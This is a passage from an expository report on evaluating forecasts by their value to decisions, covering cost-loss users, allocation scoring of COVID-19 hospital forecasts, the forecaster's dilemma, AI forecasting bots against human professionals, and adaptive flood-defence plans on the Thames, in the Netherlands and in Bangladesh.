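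Users also have to act at the right probability. In *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an ECMWF newsletter article, Richardson looks at forecasts made six days ahead of unusually warm air over Europe in early 1998. A user with a ratio of 0.1 who acted whenever the probability reached 10% got 40% of the possible value. If the same user had waited for a probability above 50%, the forecasts would have been worth nothing.

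Extra accuracy that barely changes an average score can still be worth a lot to people guarding against something rare and severe. Enlarging an ensemble beyond 30 to 50 forecasts does little for its Brier skill score. But for an event that happens 1% of the time, and users with mostly low cost-loss ratios, Richardson finds potential gains from ensembles of several hundred. A forecaster who estimates the chance by counting 50 runs can't get a figure between zero and 2%, which is too coarse for someone who should act at 1%.

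The users in these studies are imaginary and always follow the rule exactly, so the figures are for potential value. The forecasts have also improved. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* reports that ECMWF's nine-to-ten-day forecasts are now as good as its four-to-five-day forecasts used to be.

### Sharing out hospital supplies

Covering a slab is a yes-or-no choice, but many decisions are about dividing something up. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to build a score for any decision. The evaluator specifies the loss from each action under each outcome, finds the action that looks best according to the forecast, and scores the forecast by the loss from that action under the outcome that occurred. Any score built this way is proper.

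The decision is how to divide a fixed stock of medical supplies among the American states. The best division under a forecast makes the chance of running short the same in every state, because otherwise moving a unit to a state with a higher chance would reduce the expected shortage. Once the actual need is known, the forecast's score is the shortage under this division minus the shortage that would have remained with perfect foresight.

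Gerding and colleagues applied it to forecasts that research teams had sent to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a shared archive, before and during the first Omicron wave of 2021–22. Each forecast gave the number of people entering hospital in each state 14 days later. The imaginary stock was 15,000 units, one per patient, which was less than the country needed at the peak and more than it needed before and after. For comparison, they also divided the stock by population, which requires no forecast. The standard score in this field, the weighted interval score, is close to the continuous ranked probability score. The table gives averages over 13 weeks for some of the methods, and lower is better in both columns:

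| Method | Avoidable shortage (units) | Standard score |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast of the Hub's teams | 389 | 70 |
| Division by population | 464 | none |
| CU-select model | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns model | 526 | 67 |
| Assume the latest figures continue | 594 | 93 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha model | 1,473 | 155 |

The same four of the nine forecasting methods ranked highest on both scores. But the method with the best standard score ranked only fourth at dividing supplies, and an official who used it would have done worse than one who divided the stock by population. Only the combined forecast did better than population shares, cutting the avoidable shortage by 75 units, or 16%. On this evidence, the standard score is useful for rejecting bad models but less reliable for choosing among good ones, though some of the differences between the top four may be due to chance.

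For 3 January 2022, near the peak, the standard score and the score for dividing supplies ranked the models differently. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, and three of the other nine models had better standard scores. CU-select was still the best at dividing supplies, because its forecasts were roughly in the right proportion across states. The JHUAPL-Bucky model had the second-best standard score, but it would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. In an example with two places, Gerding and colleagues show that doubling both forecasts leaves the division of supplies, and so its score, unchanged.

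The choice of model matters most when the stock is close to the total need, because a much smaller stock will all be used wherever it is sent, and a much larger one leaves nobody short.

The exercise is hypothetical, and Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that the teams didn't know they would be scored this way and might have submitted different forecasts if they had. The method also suits only supplies such as beds or oxygen, which treat the sick without changing how many people fall ill. Vaccines would change the outcome the teams were forecasting. The score doesn't account for fairness between states.

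### Judging only the disasters

Courts and newspapers usually judge experts by whether they predicted the disaster that happened, rather than by their whole record of forecasts. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Conversely, the economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior foresight.

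If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, a forecaster's best strategy is always to predict one, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. In the earlier example, judging only the period with the disaster gives A a penalty of 0.98 and B 0.64. A third forecaster, C, who says 100% in every period, gets a perfect 0. Yet a user who pays 5 for protection would spend 500 by following C, five times the cost of never protecting.

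The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities, where it is harder to spot. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and used it as the forecast. An "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5 to it. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16.

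Very high outcomes are mostly cases in which luck pushed the result upwards, so even the best possible forecast will usually have been too low. When the outcome was 2, the honest forecast averaged 0.67 and the extremist's averaged 3.17, which is slightly closer. The effect disappears when luck plays only a small part, so it is worst for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and financial crises. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. A manager who reviews the forecasts only on such days will find them too low, even if they were as good as anyone could make them.

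The remedy is to keep the quiet periods in the score and decide in advance which thresholds matter. For a river, these might be all water levels above the top of the levees. The judge adds up the Brier scores for the chance of exceeding each of those levels, on every day of the record. This penalizes an alarmist for every day without a flood. When Lerch and colleagues did this with simulated outcomes, counting only thresholds in the top 5%, the honest forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. A judge can also safely sort the record by forecast, for example by looking at all the periods that B marked 20%.

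A judge can also decide in advance which users to count. Suppose the judge counts only users with ratios up to 0.1, each facing a loss of 100. Over the 100 periods, these users pay on average 90 more with A than with a perfect forecast, 45 more with B and 495 more with C. B is now clearly ahead of A, and C's alarmism gives it no advantage.

In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, statistical tests that used weighted scores were generally no better at picking the right forecast than tests that used ordinary scores, and were sometimes much worse. The ordinary logarithmic score uses all the data, including the uneventful days. The reason to weight a score is that some errors do more harm than others.

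### Warnings of tipping points

Sorting by outcome also distorts the evidence on tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system such as an ice sheet or an ocean current changes abruptly. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for giving early warning of them. Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, so each reading resembles the previous one more closely. In the most common method, researchers watch for a rising trend in that resemblance.

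No one can yet score such a trend as a forecast, because a warning that a current will collapse someday can never turn out to be false. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore want every warning to have a fixed horizon, such as the next 20 to 50 years, and a set threshold for raising the alarm, so that hits and false alarms can be counted. One summary they recommend is informedness, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. The forecast the builder used, with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, has an informedness of 0.7.

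Richardson uses informedness under another name and shows that it is the largest share of a perfect forecast's value that any user can get. The user whose cost-loss ratio equals the event's long-run frequency gets this share, so an alarm that maximises informedness suits that user best. Users with a lower ratio should want a more sensitive alarm, and those with a higher ratio a stricter one. Du Plessis and colleagues suggest a "dashboard" with different settings for different decision-makers.

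They also warn against testing an alarm only on systems that tipped. Suppose an alarm sounds for 90% of systems about to tip and 20% of the rest, and that ten systems in 100 are about to tip. A researcher who studies only those ten will find that the alarm worked for nine. But it will also have sounded for 18 of the other 90, so only a third of the alarms were right. To know how much to trust an alarm, people need an estimate of how common tipping is. Du Plessis and colleagues mention climate models, records of the distant past and expert judgement as sources for one.

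There are hardly any past forecasts of climate tipping points to score. Nobody can check a forecast of a real collapse until it has happened, so researchers test the warnings mainly on runs of climate models, in which some systems tip and others don't. The models' mistakes carry over into these tests. The warning method also assumes that the pressure on the system keeps changing in the same direction and that the system is already close to its tipping point. There is no accepted way to put a probability on those assumptions, so the stated uncertainty of a warning leaves out what may be the largest part of the uncertainty.

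### Scoring the questions

None of these scores measures whether a question was worth asking, so a forecaster can score well on questions that make no difference to anyone. Few researchers have studied how to choose what to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute report *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring questions by how much their answers would change a belief about something important.

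The method starts with an "ultimate question" about the distant future. Experts name earlier events that would change their answer, and arrange them in a tree of steps leading towards the outcome. Forecasters then estimate the probability of each event, and the probability of the ultimate outcome if the event does or doesn't happen. If U is the ultimate outcome and c is the earlier event, the question's value is

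$$P(c)\,D\big(P(U\mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)+P(\text{not }c)\,D\big(P(U\mid \text{not }c)\,\|\,P(U)\big)$$

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability is from another. The whole expression is how much the forecaster expects the answer to improve their logarithmic score on the ultimate question. Dividing it by the largest possible value gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer should remove.

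Suppose a forecaster puts an outcome at 10%. An earlier event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate would rise to 30%, and if it doesn't, the estimate would fall to 5%. Learning whether it happens should remove about 14% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Another event might raise the estimate to 80%, but if it has only one chance in 1,000 of happening, learning whether it happens should remove only 0.4%.

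The trial concerned whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters rated a selection of these against ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 new questions in the comparison scored higher than every popular one. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best popular question scored 0.28% of the maximum. The best new one, about AI causing large numbers of deaths without an effective response, scored 6.3%, so even it would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

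The scores depend on whose belief the answer would change. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts, most of whom were more worried about AI, also valued questions about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. McCaslin and colleagues have a second score, which measures how much an answer should narrow the disagreement between two people. It is negative when both expect the answer to drive them further apart. This score may be more useful for planners who face deep uncertainty because experts disagree.

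An answer that changes planners' beliefs may not change their decision. A question with a high score is therefore only a candidate signpost, and planners would still have to decide which answer should trigger a response.

The ratings also came from only eight people, who made very quick judgements about remote possibilities. The first questions resolve in 2030, when the researchers plan to check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

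## Experiments with forecasters and decision-makers

Past forecasts come from whoever happened to make them, and it is usually unknown what their users would have done without them. Researchers can address both problems with experiments. They can ask many people the same questions and train a randomly chosen group, or give people different forecasts and compare their decisions.

### What vague words cost

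Between 2011 and 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American spy agencies, ran a series of forecasting tournaments on world politics. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date, or whether China's economy would grow faster than a certain rate in a given quarter. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers who answered online with numerical probabilities. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and gave a randomly chosen subset an hour of training in probability. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters", and they generally stayed ahead in later years.

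Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used the project's records to test a common objection to precise forecasts. A leading textbook on intelligence questions whether a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance in anything but greater conviction. American analysts tend to share this doubt and report probabilities in words. Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, to the precision a phrase would have conveyed, and measured how much worse the Brier score became.

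They tried several scales. An analyst who writes "we judge that" tells the reader only that something is more likely than not, so on this scale every forecast below 50% became 25% and every forecast above it became 75%. Low, moderate and high confidence make three steps, at about 17%, 50% and 83%. The official list of phrases, which runs from "remote" to "almost certain", makes seven. The table gives the median loss of accuracy:

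| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Three confidence levels | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

This is the best experimental evidence for the rival view that precision matters. Every group lost accuracy on every scale, and the best forecasters lost the most. But most of the loss disappeared with seven steps, which fits the claim that extra accuracy adds little beyond some point. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 steps.

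The average losses are larger than the medians, reaching 562% for superforecasters on the two-step scale, but a few questions can dominate an average. For example, a superforecaster who gives a 2% chance to something that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the penalty to 0.0625, about 156 times as much.

The cost-loss rule gives a better idea of the harm. Rounding 2% to 25% changes the choice of exactly those users whose cost-loss ratio lies between the two numbers. Richardson's published estimates, which cover uses from raisin drying to winter roads, put most real users in that range. Even official phrases can mislead them. Forecasts of 6% and 19% both count as "very unlikely", so a user with a ratio of 0.1 can't tell from the phrase whether to take protection, though they should at 19% and not at 6%.

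The effect of rounding differed most between forecasters at extreme probabilities. When Friedman and colleagues divided the scale into seven equal steps, rounding forecasts below 14% or above 86% worsened superforecasters' forecasts by a median of 32%. Across all forecasters, it improved the median forecast by 0.5%, because it moderated the forecasts of overconfident people. In comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman noted that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. A planner guarding against a rare disaster therefore has the most to gain from a precise probability, provided it comes from a forecaster with a good record.

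Other people can learn at least part of the skill. Forecasters who had the hour of training, and those who worked in teams, could use finer scales than the rest. The project assigned both training and teamwork at random, so they probably caused the difference. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once Friedman and colleagues accounted for forecasting skill.

Precision also mattered less at longer range in *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft that used a smaller set of 288 questions. For forecasts made less than about a month before a question closed, leaving out the very easiest, superforecasters' median loss from rounding to two steps was 757%. For forecasts made at least 83 days ahead, it was 63%. The losses for all forecasters were 42% and 12%, respectively. The average forecast came only about ten weeks before its question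 closed, so these data can't show how much precision matters over ten years, though the trend favours the RAND argument.

Friedman and colleagues did not measure whether any decision would have changed. They acknowledge in the draft that greater accuracy will not always improve decisions, that a shift from 55% to 60% may often make no difference, and that they knew of no systematic analysis of where it does. They reply that nobody knows in advance which small shift will prove decisive, and that writing down a number costs far less than reorganising the intelligence agencies, which governments have done repeatedly on weaker evidence. This is a good reason to stop discarding accuracy that forecasters already have, but it does little to show whether additional accuracy is worth paying for.

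Their example of the harm a vague phrase can do is the Bay of Pigs invasion. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable. Kennedy might still have gone ahead if they had told him 30%, but he would have known that they thought the plan would probably fail.

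### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Few studies have tested forecasts over decades. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, found that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the figures needed to check them may no longer exist in a reliable form. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by asking specialists precise questions in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in 2022 and reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024).

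The 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region would break away. To give forecasters a fair chance of being right, Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. For nine of the 40 border questions, the border changed or the region broke away.

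The next table compares the forecasters' average Brier scores with the score from giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that eventually happened. This is a demanding baseline because nobody could have known that share at the time.

| Questions and forecasters | Brier score | Score of the baseline | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 56% |
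| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 25% |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 24% |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 28% |

Forecasters beat the baseline on both subjects, and specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. (The baselines that Tetlock and colleagues use are slightly harder, with a separate frequency for each horizon, and the specialists on nuclear weapons beat those too.)

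Accuracy did fall at longer ranges. The average penalty rose by about 0.002 for each extra year on the nuclear questions and by 0.005 on the border questions. Part of this rise occurred because more of the events had happened by the later dates. Only one of the 42 nuclear questions had come true after five years, and five had after 25, so a forecaster who gave every event a probability of zero would also have scored worse at the longer range.

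Measuring how well forecasters rank events avoids this difficulty. The score is how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports that specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons even at 25 years, and generalists scored 0.89. On borders, both groups scored at least 0.75 at every horizon. The follow-up attributes these high scores to a mixture of easy questions and unusually good forecasters.

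The sample is small. Three countries account for all the nuclear events, only four of the forecasters in 1988 were specialists, and people gave quick answers in about an hour. The scale was also too coarse, with steps of ten percentage points. Someone who saw a steady 2% risk in every five-year period should have answered 2% for the first period and about 10% for all 25 years, but had to answer zero for the first. In all, 65% of the answers were zero.

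The forecasters in the RAND study were good at identifying which countries to worry about, which is what a planner needs when choosing signposts. They were not predicting dates, and their scores depended very little on whether they knew North Korea would test in 2006 or 2016. But they underestimated border changes at every horizon, significantly so at five years, so someone relying on them would have worried too little about the kind of event that takes governments by surprise.

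Some decisions depend on long-range forecasts. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, quotes a demographer's point that population projections lead governments to raise taxes and cut benefits. It argues that such forecasts must state their uncertainty openly. Pension planners need numbers even for the distant future, but a single number is a poor guide at that range.

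### Deciding with a forecast in hand

None of these forecasters had to act on their answers. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) gave volunteers a problem close to the builder's. Each volunteer played the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads before a cold night or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Others also saw how uncertain that forecast was, and others got advice on whether to salt.

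In three experiments, volunteers who saw information about the forecast's uncertainty made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature. They salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it was not, and they trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, volunteers who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act, and information about uncertainty reduced this reluctance.

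In a later experiment with the same task, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) advised volunteers when to salt roads, and some of the advice proved to be a false alarm. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both. A ministry with an unpopular trigger might therefore do better to publish the probability behind it than to make it slightly more reliable.

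The road-salting experiment is an easy case for probability forecasts, however. The volunteers made decisions for many nights in a row and found out each morning whether the road had frozen, so they could learn how far to trust the forecast. The cost of salt and the size of the penalty were also fixed. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can be sure that the probability is reliable, and the decision may be made only once.

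*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals, whose decisions look more like that. Those who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read vague ones, and more willing to gather further information. This runs against the common worry that exact numbers give officials false confidence and make them reckless. It also fits the RAND study's recommendation that forecasts be used to prompt another look.

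The worry was better founded for the people producing the numbers. When the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, having to use numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating. That matches the finding that rounding slightly improved the typical extreme forecast in the tournament. The experiments with professionals were surveys, though, and officials who ask for more information in a survey may not do so in a crisis.

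### Scenarios change minds, but do they prepare anyone?

Scenario work relies on people's judgement more than any other method in this field, but experimenters have tested it much less than forecasting. In *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016), Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi describe the evidence for its effect on executives as "almost nonexistent" and say that the few earlier experiments reached conflicting conclusions.

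Their own study took place in workshops on American transport infrastructure, a subject that suits scenarios because roads and ports take years to plan and last for decades. The participating companies and agencies meant to use the results in their planning, which made the exercise more realistic than a classroom test. Two to six days before each workshop, before anyone had seen a scenario, the researchers asked every participant whether to invest in each of several pieces of infrastructure. The participants then worked with scenarios, four of which the researchers had prepared, and judged the investments again.

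*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports the full results of three field experiments. Contrary to earlier findings, using several scenarios did not make experts more or less confident overall. But after using a scenario, they found an investment more attractive if it was useful in that scenario and less attractive if it was useless.

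That movement may mean that an expert has learned something about the investment, for instance that a port they had thought redundant would be valuable if trade shifted to another coast. This is how stress-testing should work. But a scenario carries no probability, and imagining a future is not evidence that it will happen. If an expert comes to favour the port only because they spent a morning imagining a world that needs it, whoever wrote the scenarios has steered the decision. Working through all the scenarios protects against this to some extent, since an investment that gains in one may lose in another, and an investment that gains in most of them is a candidate for the robust choice.

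Phadnis and colleagues measured what experts recommended. They did not test whether the experts' organisations coped better when something unforeseen happened, which is what the claim about reducing surprise depends on. Testing this would require randomly assigning dozens of organisations to do scenario work or not, then waiting years for a shock that broke the assumptions of both groups. A simulated crisis could shorten the wait, but it would test people against surprises that somebody had thought of.

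Changing a judgement may also not be enough to change what an institution does. In *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, an essay on the scenarios that banks and regulators use, the psychologist Clayton (2026) argues that futures from formal models often fail to guide action, partly because people cannot picture themselves in them. Clayton proposes that a scenario guides action when people can imagine it and rehearse what they would do. Clayton reports no experiment and acknowledges that a good story can mislead as easily as it can sharpen judgement. A vivid but very unlikely scenario is the kind that would have moved the transport experts' judgements in the wrong direction.

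Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a remedy in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*. They suggested that planners first write scenarios, then ask what events to expect in the next few months or years if the world were heading towards each one. Forecasters would estimate the probabilities of those nearer events, and their forecasts could be scored. Planners would use changes in the probabilities to judge which scenario to take more seriously.

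The idea would connect scenarios to evidence, which they lack, and give forecasters questions that somebody needs answered. Its weakness is the link between near-term questions and long-term outcomes. A forecaster may be very good at judging whether a treaty will survive the year and still know little about how the treaty affects the chance of a war in 20 years. The Conditional Trees trial comes close to measuring that link, but even its best question would have left most of the uncertainty in place. The trial also did not start from scenarios or follow anyone's decision.

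### When accuracy becomes cheap

Scoblic and Tetlock's plan would have been expensive in 2020, because good forecasts took skilled people a long time. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. AI systems now do much of the same work in far less time.

The forecasting website Metaculus tests its best human forecasters against AI programs, which it calls bots, on questions about current events. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes questions from the spring 2026 round, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March. In the latest round, which Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points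 per question, far less than chance variation between questions could produce. Four of the professionals still finished above every individual bot. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

Other tests agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that the leading systems had caught up with superforecasters on its own benchmark. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year before that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now thinks that they are close. (He works with a company that sells AI forecasts.)

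Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the IARPA project and sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark's example questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be settled from a database, whereas clients bring new situations with little data. The company has an obvious interest, but its point matters under deep uncertainty, where the forecasts people need most are the ones for which neither humans nor machines have a record. Forecasts on well-covered subjects can also be biased. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, in which forecasts generally matched how often things happened but showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

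A forecast is worth buying when it improves a decision by more than it costs. If extra accuracy adds little to most decisions, as in the RAND argument, that was a good reason not to pay a team for several weeks of work. But even a small improvement can justify a forecast that is almost free. The claim about diminishing returns could therefore be true and still be no reason to forgo a forecast on any question that an AI system can answer well.

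AI forecasts also make it much easier to watch for reasons to revisit a decision. Suppose a ministry has 50 signposts and wants a forecast for each one every quarter. At $3,000 a forecast, that would cost $600,000 a year, and few ministries would pay it for a plan that may never need changing. With AI forecasts, the main constraint is people's attention. If each signpost has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each quarter, the ministry will average ten false alarms a year, and officials may stop attending reviews after so many pointless ones. The ministry would need to be stricter about what counts as a trigger, or to use early alarms only to start cheap preparations, as Haasnoot and colleagues suggest.

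Using more bots doesn't ensure better forecasts, either. In the summer round, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, while a team of the best ten trailed by 0.26. A planner still needs a track record to know which systems to rely on.

Cheap forecasts don't help a government that needs more time to respond than the warning gives it. The tournaments mostly score questions that close within months, so they also provide no evidence about whether AI systems can forecast 25 years ahead, which would take 25 years to test.

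Planners also need to know what would happen under each of their options, and AI is further behind at forecasting this. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) than on ordinary ones. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an option would cause. For example, voters might vote out a government because the economy is already doing badly. A forecaster could then correctly say that the economy is likely to be weak if the opposition wins, even though the opposition would not have weakened it. Boettiger's fishery manager had a similar problem with an accurate model.

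Nobody can rerun an election to see what the other party would have done. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on. They can compare how well AI systems do on ordinary, conditional and causal questions when the right answers are known. Alexander grants that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the gaps in performance between the three kinds of question should be different there.

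## Forecasts in use: flood defence, disaster relief and central banks

Flood agencies and central banks cannot rerun events to see what would have happened without a forecast. Researchers occasionally find a comparison group, as they did after cash payments in Bangladesh. Usually they have only a record of what people forecast and decided, though the dates in that record can show what led someone to revisit a decision.

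### The Thames plan

Thames Estuary 2100 is the plan for protecting London and the estuary from tidal floods until the end of the century. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published it in 2012. The largest structure it covers is the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river that close against very high tides. In 2021 the barrier was almost 40 years old and nearing its 200th closure (Environment Agency, *Thames Estuary 2100*, 2021).

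The plan gives a date for each upgrade and a timetable for checking the dates. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff measure signposts every five years and review the whole plan every ten. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) lists ten signposts, including sea-level rise, river flows, and the people and property on the floodplain.

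The ten-year check found that the sea had been rising faster over the last few decades, and that the defences were wearing out faster too. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains that the review gave no reason to change the date for replacing the barrier, because the original plan had allowed for a faster rise and the sea was keeping to the expected rates. However, operators were closing the barrier often enough to justify changing the plans for the walls upstream. Frequent closures add wear and leave less time for maintenance, and with higher walls, operators could leave the gates open on the more moderate tides.

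The agency published the updated plan in May 2023. The main dates, from the London partnership and the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, are these:

| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
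| Replace the barrier | 2070 | 2070 |

Planners now allow 30 years between choosing a new barrier and finishing it, up from 20. They have moved the decision earlier to match this longer estimate of the response time.

The agency reviewed the plan in 2016 and 2021 because reviews were scheduled then, not because a signpost had crossed a trigger. It used the readings to decide which dates to move. It published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in August 2026, again roughly on time. A timetable is less sophisticated than a system of triggers, but it lets a review start without anyone having to persuade a minister that a noisy reading is a real signal. The drawback is delay, which is tolerable for slow changes. Even if the sea rose by 15 mm a year, it would rise only 15 cm in the ten years between full reviews.

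The forecasts that went wrong were about costs and the condition of the defences. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates the cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, around 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because of inflation and partly because defences are deteriorating faster than expected. Engineers finished a ten-year refurbishment programme in March 2025, but the earlier deadlines will help only if the remaining work is done on time, and the agency shares that work with landowners and local councils. The plan's advisers have written to the government asking for long-term funding and for legal force in planning decisions, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. It will not be clear for decades whether the new dates are better than the old ones.

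### The Dutch signal group

The Dutch Delta Programme also reviews its main strategies on a schedule, every six years. But each year a signal group of experts from research institutes and government agencies advises the Delta Commissioner, who leads the programme, on developments that might affect those strategies.

The group's best-known warning concerned Antarctica. Research published in 2016 suggested that the ice sheet could break up much faster than scientists had assumed, in which case the sea might rise far more than the programme had planned for. The Dutch responded in 2019 with a research programme on what they could do if the rise accelerated, but they did not start building. In 2020 they finished the first six-yearly review and kept the main strategies with limited changes.

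This warning came because scientists had changed their minds about a mechanism. No Dutch tide gauge had crossed a trigger, the kind of signpost that Haasnoot and colleagues tested for the same programme. The scientists' new view was enough to justify a cheap step that would shorten the response time later. This is probably the clearest case in flood defence of a forecast proving useful by reopening a question, although the expensive decisions still followed a fixed schedule.

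Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, New Zealand researchers who worked with the signal group, report testing a signal for river floods in *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate*, a 2020 guide for councils. The signal was more likely to be right than wrong, but they did not think it reliable enough to justify investment by itself. They therefore advise councils to watch social and economic signposts as well, and to agree in advance who will decide that a trigger has been reached. Residents found it easiest to say what they did not want to happen, which gave the councils a starting point.

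### Cash before a flood in Bangladesh

Families on the banks of the Jamuna, the main channel of the Brahmaputra in Bangladesh, have days to respond, compared with decades for Dutch planners. Aid has usually reached these families long after a flood. After the 2019 floods, relief typically took around 100 days to arrive.

In 2020 United Nations agencies tried deciding everything in advance, including who would receive money and what forecasts would trigger the payments. The trigger had two stages, both based on the same gauge on the Jamuna. Preparations would start if a forecast ten days ahead gave at least an even chance of a flood of the size expected once in five years. Payments would follow if the national flood centre predicted, five days ahead, that the river would rise 0.85 metres above the official danger level. The forecasts met the first condition on 4 July and the second on 11 July.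 The World Food Programme then sent 4,500 taka, about $53, by mobile phone to each of 23,434 households, roughly $1.2 million in total.

In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill and colleagues compared households that received the payments with similar ones that did not. During the flood, recipient households were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating. Three months later, their adults and children were still eating better, and the households had lost fewer assets and borrowed less on costly terms. Recipients were not chosen at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the survey missed. The results agree with an earlier evaluation of payments that the Bangladesh Red Crescent made before the 2017 flood, which found better access to food and less high-interest debt.

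Neither study shows what the forecast was worth. Both compared households that got cash with households that didn't, and $53 helps a poor family whether or not anyone has predicted a flood. The forecast allowed the money to arrive earlier, and to measure the value of that timing, researchers would have to compare households paid before the flood with others that got the same sum afterwards. The 36% is therefore best read as the value of the whole system. The forecast is one part of that system, and even a perfect one would have been little use if the agency had not finished collecting phone numbers before 11 July.

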